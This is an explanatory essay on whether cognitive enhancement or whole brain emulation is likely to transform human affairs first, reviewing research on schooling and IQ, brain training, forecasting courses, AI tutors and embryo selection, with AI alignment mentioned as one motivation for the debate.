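# Better-Trained Human Minds or Brain Emulations First: The Likely Order and the Trade-offs

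## What is being compared, and why would the order matter?

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would, even over years. Cognitive enhancement is any deliberate improvement of human thinking ability, whether by training, drugs, genes or devices. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. People have long trained one another to think, but no course reliably turns average students into leading scientists. For about two decades, a small group of philosophers, economists and neuroscientists has asked which of the two is likely to transform human affairs sooner, and whether society should try to influence the order. The order matters because whoever has the first technology will make many of the decisions about the second.

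### Emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard description of brain emulation. It proposes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. An older, informal name for this is uploading.

Suppose a tax accountant dies and leaves her brain to an emulation project. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of all the brain's neurons and the connections between them. The connectome is static, so to make it run, programmers also need rules for how each neuron responds to incoming signals and for plasticity, the changes in neurons and connections by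 which a brain learns and remembers. If all this worked, the program would remember the accountant's first flat, complain about the same clients, and learn next year's tax code about as fast as she would have.

A simulation only has to reproduce a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation must also reproduce its internal workings. Sandberg and Bostrom define the distinction mathematically. A system has an internal state x, which changes by a rule f that also takes in inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)); its output is a function of that state. A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail the strict version of this test, because chaotic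 systems that start with tiny differences soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then have to do something the original might have done, but not exactly what the original would have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report having none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Max Schons, who led the project, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that large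 language models are "in a sense" already brain simulators.

Brain emulation can also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale starts with a parts list and a complete scan, followed by a model that shows generic brain activity, such as sleep and waking, and then one with the full human capacity to learn but no particular person's memories. The next level is an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills, and above that is an emulation that can do that person's job. Most arguments about order concern these upper levels. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether such a program would be conscious or would be the same person, and a program could do an accountant's work without anyone having answered those questions.

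Two lesser products might appear on the way to a full emulation. A partial emulation reproduces some functions or parts of a brain but not a whole person. Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual. Bostrom writes in an article for The Conversation that programmers might cobble it together once they had learned a few more of the brain's basic tricks.

### Enhancement and training

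Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define cognitive enhancement broadly enough to include coffee, e-mail and peer-reviewed journals, and call education the "prime example". The comparison with emulation covers only enhancements that improve a person's own thinking. A pill that let people hold more items in mind at once would count, as would a course that taught civil servants to put numerical probabilities on their predictions and score themselves afterwards. The course is an example of cognitive training, which is enhancement through instruction and practice alone and includes schooling, memory exercises and lessons in reasoning.

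Training can produce enormous gains on the practised task. Bostrom and Roache report improvements of 1,000% or more from memory tricks, compared with a typical 10–20% on some laboratory task from drugs and other biomedical methods. But memory tricks help with little besides memorising, while a drug that acts on working memory might help a little with everything that uses it. Psychologists use the term "far transfer" for practice that improves performance on tasks unlike the practised ones, as it would if memorising digits made someone better at spotting a flaw in a contract. Much of the case for improving humans first depends on gains that are both this broad and large. "Strong enhancement" means producing many people at or beyond the level of today's most able thinkers.

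Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulation might count as a radical form of human enhancement. The two are still worth separating, because an enhanced person has one body and one working life, while the operator of an emulation could copy it, pause it or, given enough hardware, run it faster than any living brain.

### What an IQ point is

Writers on enhancement usually state its size in IQ points. An IQ test measures how well a person solves a range of problems, such as completing patterns, defining words and repeating lists of numbers, compared with other people of the same age. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a common measure of how widely scores are spread, at 15 points. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. About one person in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740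 above 145.

IQ scores therefore measure rank, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. Online discussions of enhancement sometimes imagine teams of people with an IQ of 200, a score that the bell curve would assign to about one person in 77 billion. No test maker could find a comparison group for that score, so it means little more than "far beyond anyone we know".

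A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the share of people with very high scores. If everyone in a population gained five points, a third of a standard deviation, the share above 145 would nearly triple, from one in 740 to about one in 260. The higher scores may not reflect greater ability, however, because people can raise their scores by practising the kinds of puzzle that the tests contain.

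Even a sound IQ score measures only part of what matters. Bostrom and Roache call IQ an imperfect measure of general ability, though it correlates with better health, fewer accidents, longer life, more education and more cooperation in experimental games. They add that traits other than cognitive ability also play large roles in success. IQ tests do not measure honesty, specialist knowledge or the habit of checking one's own beliefs, and the psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued at length that a person can be intelligent without being rational. These qualities could matter as much as general ability in decisions about dangerous technology.

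### Three meanings of "first"

If "first" means first to exist, training came first long ago. A participant in one early online debate objected that it makes little sense to ask whether education will be first, since we already have it. That objection applies only to this sense of "first", which is the least interesting one.

"First" can also mean first to have a large effect, and in that sense the order is an open question. For human minds, the natural threshold is strong enhancement. For emulation, it would be enough programs, running cheaply and quickly enough, to do a noticeable share of a society's research or administration. Either technology could exist for years without reaching its threshold. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on emulation and AI risk, estimates that a single emulation running at human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 top-end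 AI chips. One such program would be a great scientific achievement but would have very little influence. Enhancement can also be slow to have an effect, because a child born after genetic selection needs more than twenty years to become a researcher. If emulations spread fifteen years after selection began, selection would have come first without affecting how people handled them.

Governments and donors can also decide which to fund first. Schooling takes up a large part of public budgets, but very little of that money goes to research on how to make people think better in general. Bostrom and Roache found that researchers struggled to get grants for work on cognitive enhancers unless they could tie it to a disease. Emulation is also a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and the 2026 memo puts its dedicated funding at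 probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

Funding a technology does not guarantee that it will be developed. An essay from the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 project describes the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project, which took up related goals in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than its founders expected. Donors also do not have to fund technologies in the order they are likely to mature. Someone who expects emulation to take fifty years might still fund it now because so few others do.

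### Why order can matter if both arrive anyway

The debate is based on the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, started from the premise that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and promises large profits, because there are many independent powers and a ban has to hold everywhere. But people can influence the pace of different lines of work, and so perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's examples were developing vaccines before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves.

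In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) use low-emission energy as their model case, where advancing a substitute early reduces the harm from what it replaces. They say the approach requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as one of several aids to policy.

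The order of enhancement and emulation matters because the technology that comes first affects who makes the rules for the other, even if both will be in wide use by 2100 whatever anyone does. If strong enhancement comes thirty years earlier, the legislators and engineers who decide whose brains to scan, how to test the results and whether a copy may own property will include many people as able as the best now alive. If emulations come thirty years earlier, emulated researchers, or the firms that own the computers they run on, will have a large say in what happens to the brains of everyone still living in a body.

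This reasoning can fail in several ways. The gap between the two arrivals might be too short for the first to affect the second. More capable people might build dangerous things sooner. Bostrom concedes in The Conversation that enhancement would hasten the day when machines overtake humans, though he thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. The commercial pressure that defeats bans may also outweigh anything a few well-meaning funders do to influence the order.

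### How the question arose

In 1994, the economist Robin Hanson published an essay titled "What If Uploads Come First". Within a few paragraphs, Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended pursuing intelligence augmentation vigorously and mentioned that it might be important to reach superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond the human level, through uploading rather than artificial intelligence.

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The participants set aside social consequences and ethics to focus on what emulation would require. However, the roadmap did list estimating the risk that AI would overtake emulation as one use of a forecast.

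The explicit comparison developed on internet forums in the early 2010s. One typology classified futures in which human values survive according to whether uploads, "intelligence amplification" or AI that programmers write from scratch came first. Under amplification it listed cloning exceptional scientists, genetic enhancement, drugs and brain–computer interfaces, but not training. When readers objected that better humans and better machines would develop side by side, the author added a category for that. In a later thread, a contributor suggested that a pill worth 50 IQ points would not make anyone rational but would make its users better students in a rationality course, a view that treats training and biological enhancement as complementary.

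The third type in the typology is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all mental work and is not copied from a person. Many of the forum writers cared about order mainly because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. They hoped that more capable humans, or emulated ones, would have a better chance of solving it.

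Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the discussion to a wider public. Bostrom preferred to enhance human cognition first, so that more competent people would oversee the arrival of machine intelligence. He was much more guarded about emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant pages, lists the conditions under which promoting emulation looks better.

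Interest in emulation revived when forecasts for AGI shortened. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford that May, co-chaired by Sandberg. Earlier discussions had generally assumed that emulation was distant. The organisers now asked whether a concerted effort could speed it up enough for human-based software to exist alongside AGI, and so make an unaligned AGI less dangerous. They called this differential technology development, and said it could work only if AGI was not extremely close, if money and effort could accelerate emulation, and if doing so brought no new dangers. The participants voted on project proposals, and the winners received development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

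## How much can training improve human thinking?

Longer schooling has the best evidence of any method tried for raising intelligence test scores. Children who do well on these tests also tend to stay in school longer, so comparing graduates with early leavers does not isolate the effect of schooling. Researchers could not make some children leave school early as an experiment, so they have relied on differences in schooling caused by birth dates and changes in the law.

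### Schooling

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. They included only studies that had a way to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of able children to stay in school. An extra year of education raised scores in every type of study, by an average of 1.2 to 5.2 IQ points depending on the method.

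The largest figure comes from studies of school-entry cut-offs. Two children born a week apart, on either side of the cut-off, are almost the same age, but one has had an extra year of school. Researchers work out how scores rise with age inside each class, extend that trend past the cut-off, and attribute the remaining jump, 5.2 points on average, to schooling. This is probably a poor guide to lasting ability. The children were about ten when tested, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed them into adulthood. The gain was also bigger on reading, arithmetic and other subjects that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on the remaining tests (3.8).

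Changes in the school-leaving age give a more useful estimate. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, one area at a time and in more or less random order. The army gave nearly every young man an intelligence test at about 19, so the economists Brinch and Galloway could compare men from areas that had made the change with men from areas that had not. Among more than 100,000 men, each extra year of school added about 3.7 IQ points. The average gain per extra year across all the reforms in the meta-analysis was 2.1 points, and it showed no sign of shrinking with age, even though some of those tested were over 70. Gains from special preschool programmes, by contrast, tend to fade by early adulthood.

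Other studies test people before and after their education and adjust for the earlier score. These give an estimate of 1.2 points a year, but Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, argue that even this is too high. Suppose a bright girl has a bad day when she takes the test at age ten, so her score is too low. She goes to university anyway, and at 34 she does as well as her real ability would predict. With the usual adjustment, the difference is counted as an effect of university. Eriksson and colleagues reanalysed a British cohort born in 1970, corrected for this error and for the coarse scoring of the adult test, and got 0.4 points per year of higher education, with somewhat more of the benefit in the first two years. Their criticism does not apply to the studies of leaving-age reforms, which do not depend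 on a childhood score.

Publication bias explains little of the overall result. When Ritchie and Tucker-Drob corrected for it, their estimates fell to 4.2, 1.4 and 1.1 points. However, they knew of no rigorous study of whether a second extra year of education adds as much as the first. Rich countries already keep most people in education for twelve years or more, and each further year shortens working life by a year.

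### General ability or separate skills?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a statistic called *g*, or general ability. If school raises *g*, it should help with almost any unfamiliar problem. If it raises only particular skills, a student may gain IQ points from a larger vocabulary and be no better at finding a flaw in a reactor design.

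Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to determine whether schooling raises general cognitive ability (*g*), *g* along with a few separate skills, or separate skills alone. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at school in Scotland at age 11. All of them took a set of ten tests at about 70. The statistical model that fitted best linked schooling to separate skills but not to *g*. In that model, longer schooling went with higher scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on a test of memory for stories. The other three tests all required people to hold a sequence in mind for a few seconds.

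These results come from one cohort, and more than fifty years passed between school and the final tests, long enough for an early rise in general ability to have disappeared. Ritchie and colleagues could also adjust for only one childhood test. The later meta-analysis does not settle the question, because nearly all its studies reported single tests rather than *g*. In it, reforms that raised the school-leaving age increased scores on reasoning, memory and speed by 2.3 points for each extra year of school, and scores on vocabulary and general knowledge by an uncertain 1.0, which suggests that school does more than teach facts.

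More recent evidence is mixed. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used changes to the school-leaving age in several countries and found that schooling improved people's ability to find their way around a video game, a skill schools don't teach. But *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025), a natural experiment with thousands of people and an analysis plan fixed in advance, found that extra schooling had no lasting effect on brain structure. Schooling could still improve thinking, since people can learn a great deal without changes that a brain scan would detect. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests a modest explanation for gains in reasoning: knowledge gives people better strategies, including strategies for taking tests.

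### The Flynn effect

Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far more than any single school reform can explain. The trend is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. Test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so the rise doesn't show up in reported averages.

Over fifty years, a gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 15 points, a full standard deviation. By the older norms, the share of people scoring above 145 would have risen from one in 740 to one in 44, about seventeenfold. Nobody thinks the supply of brilliant physicists rose that much between 1930 and 1980, so a good part of the gain must be something other than an increase in what IQ tests were designed to measure.

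The cause of the long-term rise in IQ scores is still disputed. Ritchie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the abilities that rose most were those least closely tied to *g*, and they think longer schooling is one plausible cause. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that Austrian scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened, which suggests that people may be specialising more. But the last sample was less than half the size of the first, and better educated. Better nutrition and health probably contributed in the earlier decades. In Norway the trend later reversed, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the scores of younger brothers fell behind those of older brothers in the same families. That points to an environmental cause, since a change in which families were having children could not produce a decline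 within families.

The Flynn effect shows that a population's average IQ score can rise by 15 points without genetic or medical intervention. The rise took two generations and was unplanned, and nobody knows how to repeat it deliberately.

### Brain training

Computerised brain training seemed to offer a shortcut to better thinking. Working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, is closely correlated with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. If a small working memory limits people's reasoning, enlarging it should make them better at everything that requires reasoning.

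Jaeggi and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that training working memory raised fluid intelligence. Their participants practised a task called the dual n-back. A square appears in changing positions on a screen while a voice reads out letters, and the player must respond whenever the position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. The program raises n as the player improves. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, separate groups trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, then took a test of abstract pattern puzzles. Training accounted for 7% of the variation in their test scores, and people who trained for longer gained more. If the result had held up, a month of this training would have rivalled a year or two of school.

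The comparison groups in that experiment did nothing between the tests. People who have spent weeks on a demanding game may expect to do better and try harder, so a fairer trial gives the control group a different demanding game. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports such a trial, in which one group of young adults did 20 sessions of the dual n-back and another did 20 sessions of tracking moving objects. Both groups improved greatly at their own task and were still better at it six months later. Neither improved on anything else, even compared with a third group that had no training. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, got the same null result with 57 people aged 30 to 60 over five weeks. A trial that small could miss a modest benefit but should detect a dramatic one.

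Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training reliably improved performance on other working-memory tasks immediately afterwards, but they did not find convincing gains in intelligence or other abilities less closely related to the training. A later meta-analysis of 3,737 people, *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024), estimated a benefit of 0.18 SD on working-memory tasks that people had not practised. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024) pooled six earlier meta-analyses and also found a small improvement in working memory.

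The broadest summary, Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive Training* (2022), covers working-memory programmes, video games, music, chess and exercise games, with 332 samples and 21,968 people. Far transfer, meaning improvement on unpractised kinds of task, averaged 0.12 SD in the raw data, or just under two IQ points. When Gobet and Sala kept only the trials with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the average fell to 0.00. No type of programme did noticeably better than the others, with averages from −0.03 to 0.02. An earlier review by Sala and Gobet, *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), found that better-designed studies of chess, music and memory training showed smaller effects.

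Forty-eight cognitive-training researchers disputed the verdict in 2019, arguing that programmes differ too much to be judged as a single class. Gobet and Sala reply that they tested for such differences and that chance accounts for the variation between programmes. Small trials with positive results keep appearing. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026), 29 nine-year-olds had six training sessions and got better at exact calculation, though not at estimating. Because the groups had only about thirty children each, the result needs repeating before anyone bases a curriculum on it. It also suggests a narrower kind of transfer, in which practice helps with schoolwork that uses the same mental steps.

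### Training in old age

The longest experiment on cognitive training is ACTIVE, an American trial that enrolled about 2,800 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to an untrained control group. Each course had up to ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks, and some participants had up to four booster sessions one and three years later. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the speed exercise, in which people identified an object at the centre of a screen while locating another near the edge, with less and less time to look.

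*Ten-year effects of the advanced cognitive training for independent and vital elderly* (2014) reports that, a decade after ten to fourteen hours of practice, people trained in reasoning were still 0.23 SD better at reasoning than the control group, and those trained in speed were 0.66 SD faster. The gains from memory training had disappeared. About 60% of trained participants, against 50% of the others, said they managed everyday tasks at least as well as when the trial began. This is weaker evidence, because people who know they have been trained may rate themselves more generously.

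Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) reports that, over twenty years, dementia was diagnosed in 105 of 264 people who had speed training with boosters (40%) and in 239 of 491 controls (49%). The researchers put the reduction in risk at 25%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent points out that none of the three original training groups, as a whole, differed significantly from the controls. The 25% figure comes from one of six subgroups. People could have boosters only if they had finished at least eight of the first ten sessions. This excluded anyone who fell ill early on, while the control group kept such people. The margin of error is also wide, from a 5% reduction to a 41% reduction.

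If the dementia result is real, it would matter a great deal to the people concerned, and it would keep some experienced scientists and officials at work for longer. But it would not make anyone sharper than they were at forty, so it matters very little for the comparison with brain emulation, which depends on how far human ability can rise above its present peak.

### Judgement and forecasting

People can also think better without gaining general ability, by making fewer predictable mistakes. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, which competed in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated probabilities for questions about elections, wars and treaties. The project randomly assigned some of them to a course, lasting less than an hour, that taught them, among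 other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that, over four years, forecasters who took the course were 6–11% more accurate than those who did not.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. If the answer is yes to 70% of a large set of questions, a forecaster who says 90% every time will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she learns that she is overconfident and says 70% instead, her average falls to 0.21, an improvement of 16%. She still can't tell which events will happen, and she would do no better on an intelligence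 test.

So a better forecasting score may reflect new knowledge, sharper reasoning, or just a better habit with numbers. Chang and colleagues found that cognitive ability and training contributed to accuracy largely independently, as one would expect if the course improved the habit. The training's benefits carried over between subjects, since the questions covered politics around the world. But the task was always to estimate a probability for a question that would have a clear answer within months. Decisions about an unprecedented technology rarely take that form, and often there are no similar past events to count.

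Training against particular biases has also done better than psychologists once expected. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which people played a computer game or watched a video about errors such as anchoring (sticking too close to the first number one hears) and confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that one is right). The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards, and the videos by at least 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% and 19%. The tests resembled the lessons, so people may again have learned only how to do well on the test.

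A follow-up by Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge in 2019 makes that less likely. They gave confirmation-bias training to 290 graduate students, some before and some after the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told the students that the training and the case were connected. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the option that the case was designed to make tempting. This is one study of one decision, but the students applied their training without being prompted, which is the kind of transfer brain training has failed to show.

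There is very little controlled evidence on longer rationality courses. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that has run multi-day workshops since 2012, surveyed participants before the workshop and about a year later, and reported improvements in areas such as well-being and personal effectiveness. The survey had no control group, and because people often book such a workshop when they have already decided to change something in their lives, many would have reported improvements anyway.

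### AI tutors and reliance on AI

If a year of ordinary school adds two points, a year of better teaching might add more. Private tutoring works well but costs too much for most pupils, so AI tutors have attracted a lot of interest. Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested one in a Harvard physics course with 194 students, each of whom took one lesson with the AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. They were tested straight after each lesson on the material it covered.

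In Nigeria, a World Bank team (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used a chatbot, with teachers present, mainly to learn English. They finished 0.31 SD ahead of pupils outside the programme on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from the extra hours. A British trial of 165 pupils later in 2025, by Google and the education company Eedi, made a fairer comparison, between pupils helped by an AI and pupils helped by human tutors alone. Human tutors checked the AI's messages before sending them. The pupils helped by the AI went on to solve 66% of the first problems on the next topic, against 61% for those helped only by human tutors.

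These figures are not comparable to the IQ results, because a gain of 0.31 SD on a test of six weeks' work is much easier to get than the same gain on a broad intelligence test. The trials measured how well students had learned the material and did not show any change in general ability. However, the Harvard and Nigerian trials used models of the GPT-4 generation, which later systems have far surpassed. Faster learning would also be valuable in itself. A biologist who reached the research frontier at 24 instead of 28 would gain four years of work with a young brain.

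The same tools can impair learning when people use them to avoid the work. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 in maths practice with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm but did not clearly improve exam results. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic (2026), 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. The half with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

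Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In procedures without the AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or patients could explain part of the fall. Still, what people do outside training also affects their skills. More than a billion people now use AI, so even a slight loss of practice could cancel the gains from a good course.

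### From a small average gain to the top of the scale

A two-point gain would be hard to notice in one person, but across a population it would have a much larger effect at the extremes, as would the five-point rise considered earlier.

Take a country with 100 million adults whose IQ scores follow the usual bell curve. Suppose a reform gives everyone one more year of school, worth the 2.06 points that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found for changes in the leaving age. Dividing by 15 gives 0.14 SD. Assume that the whole distribution shifts, so that every person gains the same amount and the curve keeps its shape. The share of people above a threshold T is then

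1 − Φ((T − 100 − gain) / 15),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number of SDs. Thresholds stay on the old scale, with no resetting of the average. The table also shows the result for a gain of 0.4 points, the estimate by Eriksson and colleagues for a year of higher education.

| Adults scoring above | No change | Gain of 0.4 points | Gain of 2.06 points |
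|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2,280,000 | 2,420,000 | 3,120,000 |
| 145 | 135,000 | 147,000 | 210,000 |
| 160 | 3,170 | 3,540 | 5,600 |

The larger gain adds 37% to the number of people above 130, 56% above 145 and 77% above 160. The percentage grows with the threshold because the number of people at each score falls proportionally faster as scores rise. If scores at that level meant what they usually mean, 75,000 more people above 145 would be a large benefit from a year of school.

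The result depends heavily on the assumption, though, which is probably wrong for this reform. A higher leaving age adds a year for pupils who would otherwise have left, and few of them were likely to score 145. If 40% of the population gained five points each and the rest gained nothing, the average would still rise by two points, but there might be hardly any more people above 145. Such a reform would also narrow the spread of scores. If the average rose by 2.06 points and the SD fell from 15 to 14.5, about 153,000 people would score above 145, which would remove three quarters of the increase. An SD of 14.3 would remove all of it. It is also unsettled whether schooling raises *g*. If it improves only particular skills, some of the people who newly pass 145 will be better at the test but not at research.

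Strong enhancement would require far larger gains. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay that favors genetic methods, sets the target at seven SDs above the average, a level it puts at one person in a trillion. It dismisses brain training as "weaksauce". If IQ is normally distributed, a gain of 2.06 points for everyone on Earth would raise the expected number of such people alive from about 0.01 to 0.03. Even raising the average person to an IQ of 145 would take about 22 extra years of school, if every year added 2.06 points.

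## Could stronger forms of enhancement arrive soon enough?

Training has never produced gains on the scale that most arguments for improving humans first require, so their proponents look to biology. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that making advanced AI safe will probably require solving philosophical problems too hard for anyone now alive to solve in the few decades available. Benson-Tilsen therefore sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above average, and no higher because that would add unnecessary risk. The figure is a guess about how hard an unsolved problem is. A smaller gain would still count as strong enhancement if it produced many people as able as today's best scientists.

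### Algernon's law

Natural selection has had a long time to produce any simple change to the brain that would make people cleverer. Algernon's law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose boosted intelligence does not last. As Benson-Tilsen states it, the law is that a change human evolution could have made but did not must be neutral or harmful for reproduction. So if intelligence itself helps people leave descendants, any change that raises it either has some other drawback or is one that evolution could not have made.

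Suppose a pill raises the level of a natural brain chemical by a fifth, and people who take it think better. Ordinary mutations could have had the same effect at any time in the past 100,000 years. Since they did not spread, the pill probably has a drawback, such as seizures or poor sleep.

There are several ways around Algernon's law. An enhancement's drawback may no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, but now its owner would only have to eat a little more. People may also accept drawbacks that natural selection would remove, such as having fewer children. Engineers can use metal, radio and electric power, which were never available to evolution. Selection in a laboratory can also be much stronger than in nature. Everyone carries many slightly harmful variants, which natural selection removes slowly because each does so little damage. Most genetic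 proposals rely on this stronger selection. They only combine variants that healthy people already carry, which makes them less suspect under Algernon's law than a new drug.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic enhancement method that parents can already buy. In ordinary IVF, a doctor collects several eggs and a laboratory fertilises them. For selection, technicians also take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait based on many genetic variants. The clinic then transfers the embryo with the highest score, and tries the next-highest if the pregnancy fails.

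Thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by a tiny amount. Researchers estimate each effect by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. An embryo's score is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the embryo carries. The average gain in IQ points from choosing the best of n embryos, rather than one at random, is roughly

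e(n) × r × 15 / √2.

Here e(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in SDs; for ten draws, it is 1.54. The term r is the score's accuracy, measured by its correlation with intelligence. The formula includes √2 because siblings' scores vary only about 71% as much as those of unrelated people.

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gave the best-known estimates. It put the SD among a couple's embryos at 7.5 IQ points, which in the formula corresponds to a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, likens this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Nobody had such a score in 2014. Gwern Branwen's cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*,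 found that the best score available in 2016 would have added about three points.

A score can also look more accurate than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up variants that were common in well-off families, whose children did well for social reasons. Those variants don't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents. The fair test is whether the sibling with the higher score is also more intelligent.

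*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) applied this test to 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Within families, the new score's correlation with a reasoning test was 0.355, compared with 0.406 among people in general, so most of the predictive power remained. The reasoning test has only 13 questions, so luck affects the results. After correcting for this and including a smaller sample of American children, the researchers estimated the correlation with general ability at 0.448.

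The table applies the formula to this score, to an older one from 2022 that accounts for 4.9% of variation in IQ, and to the assumption in the 2014 paper.

| Embryos | 2022 score | 2026 score | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

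Doubling the accuracy of the score doubles the gain, but each extra embryo helps less than the last. The tenth embryo has a one in ten chance of having the highest score so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance.

Outsiders cannot check the 2026 score because its makers use it in a commercial product and withheld the details. All three journal reviewers asked for the algorithm, and one strongly recommended rejecting the paper without it. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry, keeping about two thirds of its strength among African Americans.

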